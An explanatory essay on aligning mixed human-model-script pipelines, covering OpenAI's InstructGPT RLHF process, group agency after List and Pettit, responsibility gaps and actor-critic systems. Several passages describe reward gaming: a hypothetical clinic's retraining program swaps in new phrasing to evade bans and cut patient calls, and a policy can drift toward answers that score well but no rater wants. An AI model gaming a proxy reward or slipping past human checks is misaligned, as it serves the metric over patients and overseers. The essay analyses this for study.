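# Whether a mixed pipeline of humans, models and scripts can be aligned as one agent

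## What a mixed pipeline is and what aligning it would mean

In a mixed pipeline, people, trained models and fixed scripts each do part of a task and pass their results on. Social networks moderate posts this way. AI companies also make chatbots this way, with hired workers judging answers, models learning from the judgements, scripts throwing out bad data and managers deciding what to release. Each person, model or script in the pipeline is a component.

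Aligning an AI system means getting it to act as people intend. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) points out that researchers typically treat alignment as a property of individual AI systems. But a chatbot's behaviour results from the whole pipeline of humans, models and scripts that produced it. Whether that pipeline can itself be aligned, and whether it ever makes sense to say it has a goal, depends a good deal on how the work is divided within it.

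### One pipeline from start to finish

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes in unusual detail OpenAI's pipeline for turning GPT-3, which merely continued text, into InstructGPT, which follows instructions. The pipeline used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model toward outputs that people prefer.

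The pipeline starts with prompts, the requests the model will practise on. Most came from customers using OpenAI's online test page for their own purposes, who were repeatedly notified that the company might train on what they typed. Scripts then dropped near-duplicates, kept at most 200 prompts per customer and screened the training set for personal information. Hired workers had to write the first prompts, because customers rarely sent plain GPT-3 anything that looked like an instruction.

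About 40 contractors did the human part of the work. They wrote good answers to some of the prompts, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate them, using a set of about 13,000 prompts. The later stages started from the resulting model. The contractors also acted as raters, people who compare or score a model's outputs. They ranked between four and nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 paired comparisons.

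It is hard to say what the raters were trying to do. OpenAI asked them to infer what the customer had meant, without being able to ask the customer, and to look for answers that were helpful, truthful and harmless. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) argues that a rater could take that as a request to apply company policy, give a personal view or speak for the community, and the resulting data will mix all three. OpenAI did lean towards its own researchers' view by favouring applicants who agreed with the researchers' rankings and having the researchers answer questions about hard cases in a shared chat room. Even so, two raters agreed on only about 73 percent of comparisons, though Ouyang and colleagues consider that high for such a loosely defined task.

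OpenAI also knew about a mismatch between its training data and its final tests. It put helpfulness to the user first when collecting the data, but in the final tests it told raters to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, "since this is what we really care about".

Forty people cannot score every answer that a training run produces, so the next component is a reward model, a model trained to predict the raters' judgements. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook, derives the usual way of fitting one from the Bradley-Terry model of paired contests. Suppose each answer has some hidden positive strength, and answer A beats answer B with a probability equal to A's strength divided by the sum of both. Write each strength as the exponential of a score r, and this becomes

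P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores that the reward model gives to two answers to the same prompt, exp is the exponential function, and P is the probability that a rater prefers A. P is 50 percent when the scores are equal, 73 percent when A scores 1 higher, and 88 percent when A scores 2 higher. It depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding 10 to every score doesn't change it. Engineers fit the reward model by adjusting it to make the raters' recorded choices as probable as possible. In practice, they minimise the average of −log P over those choices.

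Reward models that OpenAI trained on four fifths of its raters predicted those raters' choices 72.4 percent of the time and the remaining raters' choices 69.6 percent of the time. Raters agree with one another at about the same rate. But the reward formula doesn't account for why raters disagree. A split of 73 to 27 gives the preferred response a reward about 1 higher, whether the minority had different taste or had noticed a factual error.

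No person takes part in the next step. The policy, which is the model under training, answers one of about 31,000 prompts, the reward model scores the answer, and an algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring answers become likelier. The algorithm maximises

average of r(x, y) − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

where x is a prompt, y is the policy's answer and r(x, y) is the reward model's score for it. The policy is π and the model it started from is π₀. KL stands for the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved from its starting point: it is the average, over answers that the policy itself gives, of log π(y|x) − log π₀(y|x), with π(y|x) the probability that the policy gives answer y to prompt x. If the two models behave identically, it is zero. The engineers choose β. A large β keeps the policy near its starting point and a small one leaves it freer to chase the score.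 This KL penalty is there because the reward model is only a stand-in for the raters, and a policy that moves far enough can reach answers that score well and that no rater would like.

Lambert also derives the ideal policy under this objective, in which the odds of giving A rather than B equal the starting model's odds multiplied by exp((r(A) − r(B))/β). Suppose the starting model gives A and B equally often and raters prefer A by 73 to 27, which corresponds to a score gap of 1. If β is 1, the ideal policy reproduces the raters' split, but if β is 0.1, it gives A about 22,000 times for every B. A real training run may not get that far, but this step can still turn a mild majority among raters into near-uniform behaviour, even if no one in the pipeline wanted that.

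Filters, the rules or classifiers that remove data or outputs before the next step, sit at several points in the pipeline. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of how AI companies choose values and data, quotes Meta as saying that it dropped comparisons between similar answers when it trained Llama 3, and that for Llama 4 it had language models help select "high-quality prompts and responses". Models therefore partly decide what counts as good data. In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a project on cleaning comparison data, however, reward models levelled off at around 74 to 75 percent when models did the filtering alone, and reached 83 percent under the full recipe with human guidance.

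OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the last steps more clearly, as the company carried them out for ChatGPT updates at the time. Engineers often tested small changes separately and then combined them into one candidate model. Automated tests measured it on mathematics, coding and conversation, in-house experts talked to it, and safety tests mainly checked whether it would help malicious users. The company then gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their ratings and usage. After that, people decided whether to release it. They could also reverse that decision, and a full return to an older version took about 24 hours.

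The pipeline is closer to a loop than a line. The customers who supplied most of InstructGPT's prompts were using an earlier InstructGPT when they typed them. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), another textbook, notes that production teams keep updating the comparison data, the test prompts, the safety policies and the reward models. Lambert describes how the recipe has also grown since 2022. By 2026, he writes, leading models go through many rounds of training, other models supply some of the ratings (outsiders do not know how many), and an automatic check often replaces the reward model for problems with checkable answers.

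### Three claims that come apart

Calling a pipeline aligned may mean that each component does what the people responsible asked of it, or that the pipeline's overall behaviour serves what those people intend. A third claim is that the pipeline is an agent, meaning a system that represents how things are, has goals, and acts on the basis of both. Philosophers have long disputed when several individuals make up one agent, but this rough definition is enough to show that none of the three claims implies another.

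A clinic might send out letters about test results using a language model to draft them, a nurse to check the facts, and a script to cut each letter to one page. The model opens with the good news, as the managers told it to, so the warnings come last and the script cuts them off. Every component does what the managers asked, but patients don't get the warnings. The pipeline as a whole isn't an agent either, because nothing in it keeps track of the warnings or works to keep them out. With a smaller typeface, the warnings would fit on the page and patients would receive them.

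Now suppose the letters fit on the page, but the model invents dosages and the nurse catches all of them. The letters that go out are exactly what the managers want, so the pipeline as a whole is aligned even though one component is badly misaligned. The pipeline is still not an agent, because a description of the error-prone model and the careful nurse already explains everything it does.

Finally, suppose the managers add a program that counts patients' phone calls after each batch of letters and retrains the model toward whatever wording brings fewer calls. The nurse has grown tired and signs without reading. When the managers ban one soothing phrase, next month's letters contain another that reduces calls just as well. This system keeps a record of the world, steers towards one result and works around obstacles, so it is reasonable to call it an agent. Neither the system nor the nurse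 is aligned, since the managers wanted informed patients and are only getting fewer calls.

Großmann proposes judging alignment against a target fixed in advance. If people may work out the intention after the harm, they can call almost any harm unintended, and no evidence could count against the claim that something was misaligned. This is a good answer to the objection that the page-cutting script was misaligned because the managers surely never wanted it to remove warnings. The rule requires somebody to have said beforehand what the target was and whose it was. Ouyang and colleagues openly wrote that their procedure aligned the model to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their raters and researchers, and they did not claim to align it to any broader notion of human values.

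There is some evidence for this beyond the imaginary clinic. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, conclude that alignment "does not compose by default". *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) describes populations of individually aligned AI agents that social influence pushes into stable misaligned states, a failure that tests of single components would miss. Großmann reviews several studies of this kind and adds that none established that the individual agents were perfectly aligned to begin with. The studies therefore give stronger support to the practical claim that safety training for each part does not secure the whole than to the strict claim that perfectly aligned parts can form a misaligned whole. In the other direction, *Artificial Organisations* (2026) reports that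 institutional structure, such as control over which component can access which information, produced reliable collective behaviour from individually unreliable AI components.

### Four questions for each case

Real pipelines are messier than the clinic, and people who argue about them often argue about different claims. Four questions keep the claims apart:

1. Does treating the whole as pursuing one goal predict its behaviour better than describing the parts?
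2. What goal is it?
3. Did any participant hold that goal?
4. Was there a working correction channel, a route by which someone who saw the whole going wrong could stop or change it?

Watching a pipeline run normally is seldom enough to tell whether it pursues a goal. According to *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026), goal-directedness involves how a supposed agent would have acted in different circumstances. Banning the phrase was a test of this sort. If the letters had lost the phrase and the calls had gone back up, a description of the parts would have been enough. But a substitute appeared, so "it reduces calls" predicts next month's letters better than separate accounts of the drafting model, the nurse and the script.

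Naming the goal takes care, because similar goals can fit the same record. "Fewer calls" and "calmer patients" predict much the same letters until the model tries leaving out the clinic's phone number, which would greatly reduce calls but do nothing to calm patients.

Drift is a lasting difference between what the whole pipeline does and what its participants intend, so a pipeline that reduces calls has drifted only if none of them wanted fewer calls. In that case, replacing people will not help much. If a manager had wanted fewer calls all along, he would be getting what he asked for, and the problem would lie with him.

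The people who can notice a fault in a pipeline may not be the ones who can halt it, so a channel for reporting faults is not always a working correction channel. InstructGPT's raters could skip a prompt whose task was very unclear and could ask the researchers questions, but neither option let them stop a training run. In the process OpenAI described in 2025, some safety tests could block a launch, while tests for hallucination and deception had mostly been used to track progress.

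The answers determine where to test and what to repair. An invented dosage is a fault in the model, which the clinic can find by testing the model and fix by retraining it. The lost warnings are a fault in the connection between components. The model, the nurse and the script would each pass further tests, so the clinic has to check what happens between them, then change the order of the letter or tell the script what it must not cut. Shen and colleagues ask for safety tests of multi-agent systems separate from those of the models inside them, and faults like this are one reason to run such tests. The program that counts calls is harder to deal with. A fresh nurse would catch some bad letters and a longer list of banned phrases would catch a few more, but retraining would keep producing letters that get past both. The managers would have to change what the program rewards or switch it off.

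## Three judges and a verdict that most of them would not reach by their own reasoning

In the clinic, the letters departed from what the managers wanted only after a program retrained a model. Groups of people can produce a similar mismatch without any software. Three honest judges who make no errors of logic can find a defendant liable even though two of them think he isn't. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) takes this example from the legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager, and it has become a common starting point for the argument that a group can have a mind of its own.

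Suppose someone sues over a broken contract. By law, the court should find the defendant liable if, and only if, there was a valid contract and the defendant's behaviour breached it. The judges think as follows:

| | Valid contract? | Breach? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | yes | no | no |
| Judge 2 | no | yes | no |
| Judge 3 | yes | yes | yes |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each judge's row makes sense. Judge 1 thinks there was a contract and the defendant kept to it. Judge 2 thinks there was no valid contract, but that the defendant's behaviour would have breached such a contract. Only the bottom row is illogical, since both premises are accepted there but the conclusion that follows from them is rejected.

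If each judge decides the whole case and the court then counts votes on liability, the defendant is found not liable by two votes to one. List and Pettit call this the conclusion-driven approach. Under the premise-driven approach, the judges vote separately on the contract and on the breach, and the court applies the law to the results. Both premises pass by two to one, so the defendant is found liable, although only Judge 3 thinks so. A different pair of judges supports each premise, and only Judge 3 is in both pairs.

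Voting on premises can even commit a group to a decision that every member opposes. Three workers who own a company must decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy protection against electrocution. They agree to do it if the danger is serious, the equipment works and the loss of pay is bearable. Each worker doubts a different one of these premises, so all three oppose the sacrifice. But each premise passes by two to one, so a vote on the premises commits them to it.

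The group's third option is to keep its vote on the conclusion and overturn one of the premises. The judges could hold that the contract was valid and that the defendant isn't liable, and infer that he didn't breach it. Legal doctrine doesn't allow a court to do this, but it is logically consistent, and other groups sometimes do it. No group can be sure of having views that follow its members' views on every question and are also consistent. List and Pettit call this the discursive dilemma.

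### Why a better voting rule does not help

Majority voting might seem to be the culprit. List and Pettit proved that the trouble goes well beyond it.

Their theorem concerns a group of at least two people who judge at least four statements: P, Q, "P and Q", and the denial of "P and Q". In the court, P would be "there was a valid contract" and Q would be "the defendant breached it". Each person's judgements are complete, which means that for every statement the person accepts either it or its denial. They are consistent, so nobody accepts both. They are also deductively closed, meaning that people accept whatever follows from the things they already accept. The group's judgements should meet the same three standards, and the rule that produces them from the members' judgements should satisfy three conditions:

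- **Universal domain.** The rule works for every combination of rational views that the members might hold.
- **Anonymity.** It makes no difference who holds which view, so two members could swap ballots without changing the result.
- **Systematicity.** The rule treats all statements alike. If exactly the same people accept two statements, the group accepts both or neither.

No rule can do all this, as the case of the three judges shows. Anonymity and systematicity together mean that only the number of people who accept a statement can count. Two judges accept P, two accept Q, and two accept the denial of "P and Q", so the court must accept all three statements or none of them. If it accepts all three, it contradicts itself, because "P and Q" follows from the first two. If it accepts none, completeness forces it to accept "P and Q", because it has not accepted the denial. But P follows from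 "P and Q", and the court has not accepted P.

Adding more people doesn't help. In a larger odd-numbered group, the extra members can come in pairs, one accepting both P and Q and the other accepting neither, which keeps the three counts equal. In an even-numbered group, a tie between "P and Q" and its denial produces the contradiction. Because the proof doesn't depend on majority voting, it also applies to a rule that requires two thirds of the votes.

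Systematicity is the easiest condition to question. List and Pettit admit that it is demanding, and a court that votes only on premises has a good reason to violate it, since the law itself distinguishes the premises from the conclusion. So the theorem still allows a group to reason consistently if it gives up at least one of the conditions.

To give up systematicity, a group must agree on which statements come first, even though one member's conclusion may be another's premise. Giving up anonymity means letting someone settle what the group thinks, perhaps only when votes clash, roughly as company directors do. A group can also give up completeness and endorse only what a very large majority accepts. With three questions to settle, requiring a majority of more than two thirds guarantees that the group won't contradict itself. Among three judges that means unanimity, so this court would decide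 nothing. List and Pettit see little use in the remaining options, which are to live with contradictions or refuse to draw out what one's views imply.

The mildest solution is to give up universal domain and have members talk until their views line up. They don't have to agree, but it must be possible to stand them in a row so that, on every statement, all those who accept it are on one side of all those who reject it. When the number of members is odd, majority voting then returns the views of the person in the middle, which are consistent because that person is rational. The three judges can't form such a row. Judge 1 is alone in denying the breach, Judge 2 in denying the contract and Judge 3 in finding liability, so each of them would have to stand at one of the row's two ends.

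### A record that the members have to live with

Many groups never vote on premises and conclusions together. They settle one question this month and another the next, with members voting for their own mix of reasons. Pettit (2003), in *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, argues that such groups still face the dilemma as their decisions accumulate. For example, a political party votes in March not to raise taxes and in June to spend more on defence. In September it has to decide whether to spend more on everything else.

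Three members might each want a different budget. The first wants no tax rise, more for defence and less for everything else. The second wants no tax rise, less for defence and more for everything else. The third wants a tax rise and more for both. Each of these budgets balances, but a majority vote on each item would produce one that doesn't, with more of both kinds of spending and no tax rise.

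The party can't ignore this if it means to achieve anything. Actions based on contradictory judgements can't all advance the same purpose, and voters and members will soon stop taking such a party seriously. It may occasionally go back on its tax or defence promise, but if it did so whenever an old decision became inconvenient, nobody could use its decisions to predict what it will do next. So it must often let its past decisions settle a new question, even when most members would now vote the other way. Pettit calls this collectivising reason. The group holds itself as a whole to the standard of consistency that only its individual members met before.

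Pettit's *Five elements of group agency* (2023) describes a simple way for a group to keep its views consistent. Members vote on each issue as it comes up and check the result against earlier votes. If there is a clash, they find the smallest set of conflicting votes and discuss which to drop. Whatever they drop, the group ends up with at least one view that a majority voted against. If they can't agree, the group may have to break up. According to the paper, later theorems have extended the difficulty to roughly any procedure that fixes the group's view on each issue from the members' views on that issue alone.

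### When a group counts as an agent

An agent needs more than consistency. *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (List, 2021) sets out three conditions: an agent must have representations, have goals, and act on the basis of both. The representations and goals needn't be conscious or humanlike. These conditions build on List's work with Pettit and match the rough definition applied to the clinic.

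The agent must also cope with a reasonable variety of circumstances. *Five elements of group agency* says that a simple robot that finds fallen bottles of different shapes and sets them upright is an agent, but a sunflower that turns to follow the sun is not. It also excludes some groups of people who clearly act together, such as strangers on a beach who form a human chain to save a drowning child. The question of what they would have done as a group if the child had been stuck on a crumbling cliff has no answer, or only a guess based on what helpful individuals tend to do. By contrast, a company or a church has procedures for working out what to do in new situations, and these survive changes of staff.

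Pettit's 2003 essay uses an opinion poll to distinguish a group agent from a mere collection. A poll may find that the public wants lower taxes, more spending on defence and more on everything else. Nobody can fairly accuse the public of contradicting itself, because it never undertook to have consistent views, and each person's own views may be consistent. A party that announced the same programme would owe its voters an explanation, because people can hold it to what it said earlier. *How to tell if a group is an agent*, a later essay by Pettit, goes further and argues that in practice only evidence of this kind of dealing between persons, direct or indirect, can establish that a group is an agent. The group agents we recognise can all make contracts and commitments.

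A group needs a way to turn the words and votes of particular people into group decisions. The philosopher Peter French called this the "corporate internal decision structure". In his account, it consists of a chart of positions that shows who has authority over what, and rules for recognising when a decision is the corporation's. A clerk who promises a customer a refund over lunch makes only a personal promise, but the company has promised once the refunds department approves it on the proper form. List mentions French's structure alongside what he and Pettit call a group's organisational structure, and compares both with the internal architecture of an AI system.

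### Looking for the beliefs and goals of a training pipeline

The judges' problem can easily arise in RLHF. Suppose a company wants to keep only answers that are both accurate and harmless, and three raters check each one. The first rater finds one answer accurate but harmful, the second finds it harmless but inaccurate, and the third finds it both accurate and harmless. A script that takes the majority on accuracy and the majority on harm will keep the answer, while one that takes the majority of the raters' overall verdicts will reject it. The engineer who wrote the script has chosen between the premise-driven and conclusion-driven approaches, quite possibly without realizing it.

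This alone doesn't make the pipeline an agent, because a few lines of code that pursue no goal can produce a verdict that most raters reject. The philosophical conditions for agency are stricter, so the next step is to check which components of InstructGPT's pipeline might meet them.

The best candidates for beliefs are the two trained models. The policy holds most of what the pipeline has encoded about the world, and the reward model represents what raters tend to prefer. The goal is harder to locate. OpenAI's instructions to raters describe one, but the training algorithm doesn't use them. Reinforcement learning instead steers the policy by the reward model's score, less the KL penalty, so the reward model both represents the raters' preferences and supplies the target. In an agent with separate beliefs and goals, a mistaken belief about what people like tends to frustrate the goal, which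 gives the agent a reason to correct it. Here a mistake about what raters like becomes part of the policy's target, and nothing during reinforcement learning checks the scores against the raters again.

One kind of inconsistency can't arise in the reward model's ranking. The model gives every answer a number, so if A scores above B and B above C, A scores above C, whatever the raters' majorities were. The arithmetic guarantees this order without any part of the pipeline detecting a conflict or considering which judgement to give up.

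OpenAI introduced a more serious inconsistency by giving raters one set of priorities for the training data and another for the final tests. A political party that had made two such decisions would have to decide which to keep. Neither the reward model nor the policy could compare the two sets of instructions. The researchers could see the mismatch, and only people at the company could have acted on it.

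This suggests that if there is a group agent here in Pettit's sense, it is OpenAI, and the training pipeline is one of the things it uses. French's structure also supports this, because managers with the authority to release a model can make a decision that counts as the company's, while a rater or a reward model can't. The clinic's retraining program, by contrast, plausibly meets List's three conditions in a crude form, though nobody could make a contract with it or remind it of a promise. Behaviour is the only evidence for an agent like that, and some AI researchers now test for such agency formally.

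### Whether a group's aims are only shorthand

Many will object that only people have intentions, and that "Microsoft intends to increase profits" is shorthand for saying that its managers, directors or shareholders do. Pettit quotes the nineteenth-century jurist John Austin, for whom a collectivity was a subject "only by figment, and for the sake of brevity of discussion". He also quotes the philosopher Anthony Quinton, who held in the 1970s that saying the working class is determined to resist a law means that all or most workers are.

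Quinton's version can't be right about the pay vote, because there the group accepts something that all its members reject. But an individualist has a better account. Each of the three workers voted on the premises and intends to go along with whatever the premises imply. Those votes and intentions completely explain why the money went on safety equipment, so it is unclear what a fourth mind would add. Even Pettit concedes that copying all the members' judgements, together with their readiness to accept the procedure, would also copy all the group's judgements.

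Townsend (2013), in *Being and Becoming in the Theory of Group Agency*, raises a puzzle about Pettit's account, on which people become a group agent by undertaking to reason as a group. It is hard to see how a collection of people could take that step unless it was already an agent. An individualist can also use this puzzle, and can easily answer it by saying that the individuals took the step when each of them accepted a rule.

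Pettit replies that depending on individuals doesn't make a group agent unreal. Human minds depend on biological material that isn't inherently mental, and few people conclude that minds are a figure of speech. Group agency depends on whether the group forms views in the light of evidence, keeps them coherent over time and acts on them. He also disputes that the workers' intentions come first. When the chair of their meeting announces that they will forgo the rise, no worker yet intends to do so, and the group's decision helps to bring about those intentions. *How to tell if a group is an agent* accordingly denies that group agents are mere fictions.

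List adds an argument from science. Economists explain firms, and scholars of international relations explain states, by treating them as agents with goals. If we can't explain how something behaves without assuming it has a property, we have provisional grounds for thinking it really has that property, as we do with gravity.

This is enough to refute Quinton, but a more careful individualist can still defend their view in small cases. With three workers and one vote, talking about the group's mind gives a slightly shorter description but predicts nothing new. It is more useful for an old party whose members have come and gone. Someone who has read the party's past commitments can often predict its next position without knowing any of the voters, whereas someone who knows only the voters' private opinions will sometimes get it wrong. An individualist can add the members' respect for those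 commitments to the explanation, but the explanation then contains everything Pettit means by a group agent, and the remaining dispute is largely about what to call it.

Pettit's argument is much weaker for a training pipeline. His groups keep themselves consistent through people who know the record, care about it and can argue over what to change. *Five elements of group agency* also requires that members acquiesce in their roles, at least in the sense of foreseeing that they contribute to what the group does. InstructGPT's contractors could probably meet that requirement, but a filter script can't. For parties and companies, Pettit could quickly dismiss the objection that a real agent's attitudes must come from its own organisation and not from remote control or advance rigging. That objection is stronger against a pipeline whose engineers choose the target, the penalty and the stopping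 point from outside.

Yet the same paper also treats ant colonies and beehives as agents, because they pursue goals through all sorts of changes in their surroundings, even though each insect does its part more or less mechanically. A pipeline that retrained itself on its own results could be an agent of that sort without any shared deliberation. Pettit doubts that humans could form a group agent the way bees do, since we can be asked to justify what we do, but most steps in a mixed pipeline may involve no humans.

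The distinction affects which corrections work. People can correct a party by pointing out that it has contradicted itself, because its members feel bound by what it said. This doesn't work on a hive, so someone has to change its surroundings or its parts instead. The same goes for the clinic's retraining program.

### Who answers for what the whole does

In 1987 the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a passenger ferry, sank in the English Channel, killing almost two hundred people. An inquiry found sloppiness at every level of the ferry company, but the courts held nobody responsible to a degree that seemed to match the deaths. List uses the case, which he takes from Pettit, to illustrate what philosophers call a responsibility gap. We would have blamed a person who had done what the company did. But if the law doesn't treat the company as capable of bearing blame, and no individual deserves all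 of it, some of the blame falls on no one. List proposes holding the company itself responsible, for instance by targeting its assets or its permission to operate.

He thinks AI systems can leave similar gaps. He sees group agents as a special case of artificial intelligence that runs on social "hardware" rather than a robot's electronics, and he expects technology to blur the boundary. People are responsible for what such an agent does only to the extent that they knowingly carried out its actions, authorised them as owners, directors or regulators, or designed the system. Similarly, we don't normally hold parents responsible for what their adult children do, even though parents do a lot to shape them.

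These roles are easy to assign, at least roughly, in an RLHF pipeline. Engineers design it and managers authorise the release. A contractor who ranked some answers months earlier has hardly carried out the finished chatbot's actions knowingly. The engineers and managers can't necessarily plead surprise when something goes wrong, because List argues that unpredictability alone doesn't excuse a manufacturer. He proposes that regulators allow autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if their makers have engineered them to be moral agents, or if an arrangement transfers liability to someone, or both. For pipelines like today's, the liability arrangement looks much more practical.

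Others doubt that a machine could ever share the blame. Hakli and Mäkelä (2019), in *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents*, argue that robots, as products of engineering, can't have the kind of autonomy that moral responsibility requires. According to List, they also reject the moral responsibility of collective agents.

The Oxford philosopher David Storrs-Fox takes a position in between in *How to Hold Mixed Human-AI Groups Responsible*. He accepts that groups of humans can be culpable. His main example is the British health service, which gave thousands of patients contaminated blood products despite knowing of the risk. Many individuals did wrong, but each one's share may have been small, and only the state as a whole seems fully culpable. Such a group can understand moral matters because its members can. If AI systems take over many of the members' jobs, the remaining people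 may still understand right and wrong. But Storrs-Fox argues that the group is culpable for an action only if it could apply that understanding to the action, which requires humans to play an appropriate part in bringing it about. He leaves the question of exactly which part to later work.

Storrs-Fox argues that the human members may not form a group agent of their own, so blaming them as a group may not avoid the problem. The left-handed employees of a company have no goals or actions as a group, because only the company coordinates them. If AI systems replaced all the right-handed employees, the left-handed ones still wouldn't become a group agent. The raters, engineers and managers around a training pipeline could be in the same position if only the models and scripts connected them. In OpenAI's case, they share an employer or client, so there is at least a company to hold responsible.

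Knudsen (2024), in *A Pluralist Approach to Joint Responsibility*, criticises the dominant theories for overlooking how diverse responsible groups are. People also blame groups that lack one or more of the capacities of a fully formed group agent. If such groups can be responsible, it would be easier to justify blaming a loosely organised pipeline. That people blame these groups is some evidence that the groups deserve it, but people also get angry at objects that cannot deserve blame, such as printers.

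Storrs-Fox's condition is stricter and gives managers something definite to check. If the clinic's nurse has time to read each letter and the power to hold it back, her moral understanding can affect what the clinic sends, and the clinic is culpable when a bad letter goes out. If the managers instead give her five hundred letters an hour, she can no longer judge what they say. She still signs every page, and patients may well blame her first because she was the last person to handle the letter. On Storrs-Fox's account, the clinic as a mixed group might then escape blame for the letter, while on List's, the managers would still have to answer for designing the work that way.

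## An actor and a critic that together pursue the reward

Some AI researchers set aside the promises and deliberation that matter to Pettit and look only at how a system's behaviour changes with its circumstances. One of their main examples is a group of just two members, both software.

In an actor-critic system, a common design in reinforcement learning, an actor chooses actions and a critic predicts how much reward each action will bring. Training pushes the actor toward the actions the critic scores highest, and pushes the critic toward predictions that match the actual rewards. Neither component has the reward itself as its objective. The actor can meet its objective by choosing an action that the critic wrongly scores highly, and the critic can meet its own by correctly predicting that an action will fail.

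Suppose the clinic uses such a pair to remind patients about appointments. The actor can send a text or place an automated phone call. The reward is 1 if the patient turns up and 0 otherwise. Patients who get the reminder turn up 80 percent of the time and those who miss it 30 percent. Texts reach 60 percent of patients and calls reach 90 percent, so the average rewards are:

text: 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.60

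call: 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.75

The critic's penalty is the square of the gap between its prediction and the reward, so its average penalty is smallest when it predicts the average reward. For calls, the average penalty is 0.1875 if the critic predicts 0.75 and 0.25 if it predicts 1. A well-trained critic therefore predicts 0.60 for texts and 0.75 for calls, so the actor chooses to call.

Then phone companies start labelling the clinic's calls as spam, and only 40 percent get through. The average reward for a call falls to 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.50. The critic lowers its prediction to match, and the actor switches to texts. The actor has no information about phone companies and the critic doesn't choose anything, but someone who knew only that the system maximises attendance would have predicted the switch.

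This depends on both parts working together. If an engineer had frozen the critic's predictions, the actor would have kept calling, and attendance would have dropped to 50 percent when texts could have kept it at 60. The pair can also fail without anyone interfering. Suppose that, before the spam labels, the critic initially predicts 0.50 for calls. The actor then sends only texts, whose results the critic predicts correctly, and never makes a call that would correct the mistake. Each component does its job as well as its evidence allows, but attendance is still 15 percentage points lower than it could be. Engineers usually deal with this by making the actor occasionally try other options. The formal versions of the example assume that the critic is right about both actions.

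### What would it have done otherwise?

The idea behind judging the pair by its behaviour comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. To predict a chess program's next move, one can assume that the program is trying to win, work out what it has reason to believe about the position, and look for the best move. This is far easier than predicting the move from the program's code or the physics of its chips. Dennett called this approach the intentional stance. It requires no view about what, if anything, goes on in the program's mind.

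In *A Taxonomy of Agents From The Intentional Stance*, Hallgren (2026) treats calling something an agent as choosing a model of it, and says people should judge that model by how well it predicts. One of his examples is a slime mould, a single-celled organism that can find the shortest path through a maze to food and quickly finds the next best path when researchers cut the first. A control theorist can model this with simple feedback loops, while a developmental biologist sees goals at several levels. Each model does better on some questions, so Hallgren doesn't try to settle which is true of the mould.

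Some philosophers would find this too permissive. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (2026) describes the position that collections of people have intentions only in an "as-if" sense, by analogy with human intentions or because a legal system declares that they do. A behavioural test can't refute that position, because it only shows whether treating a group as if it had a goal gives good predictions. That is enough for deciding how to test a pipeline, though perhaps not for deciding whom to blame.

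However, good predictions of a system's ordinary behaviour aren't enough to show that it is an agent. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents, roughly, as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions affected the world in a different way. The paper gives the example of a rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe. The rock isn't an agent, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit, by contrast, would choose a different price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

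The definition has the odd result that a thermostat alone isn't an agent, but the thermostat together with the process that created it is. If someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will still switch it on when the room is cold, but its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring. Kenton and colleagues apply the same reasoning to reinforcement learning, where the training process counts as an agent and the frozen policy it produces generally doesn't. A language model can be an exception, since it adapts without retraining when it changes its plan after a user tells it that a tool now works differently.

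*Discovering Agents* also describes a way to find out what an agent is after, using the example of a mouse on slippery ice. The mouse can go left or right, and the cheese is usually on the right. If the ice gets so slippery that the mouse mostly slides the wrong way, a mouse that knows this will set off to the left. To test whether the mouse cares about position for its own sake, an experimenter makes the chance of cheese the same wherever the mouse ends up. The mouse then stops responding to the ice, which shows that it cared about position only as a means to the cheese.

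Applied to the reminder system, this method finds two agents with different goals. Changing how often calls get through changes the critic's predictions. If those predictions are held fixed, the change doesn't affect the actor, which responds only to the scores. This result is correct within its limits, but it can mislead a safety analyst. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, pointed out in 2019 that a reasonable-looking diagram of an actor-critic system, with the critic as its only agent, implies that the system isn't trying to influence the world or the reward. In practice, the system plainly is trying to influence them. Kenton and colleagues showed that drawing the actor and critic as a single agent removes the problem, but they gave no general argument for when this is legitimate.

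### Replacing two agents with one

*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, by Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, supplies the missing argument. It starts from a causal game, a diagram of who decides what, what those decisions affect, and what each decision-maker tries to maximise. It then adds mechanisms, the rules for how each part of the diagram responds to the others. For example, whether today's call reached Mrs Jones is an ordinary variable, while the 90 percent rate at which calls get through is a mechanism, as is the actor's rule for choosing between texts and calls.

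An experimenter who blocks a single call to Mrs Jones learns little about goals, because the actor has already settled on its rule by then. The experimenter learns much more by lowering the share of calls that get through and giving the system time to adjust.

The next step is causal abstraction, which is a way of checking that a simple model is faithful to a detailed one. It needs two translations. One, written τ, turns outcomes in the detailed model into outcomes in the simple model. The other, written ω, does the same for interventions. The simple model is a valid abstraction if, for every intervention y that ω covers,

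τ(outcome of the detailed model after y) = outcome of the simple model after ω(y)

The probabilities on the two sides must match, both with and without interventions. A group counts as a collective agent when a model that replaces the group with a single agent passes this check.

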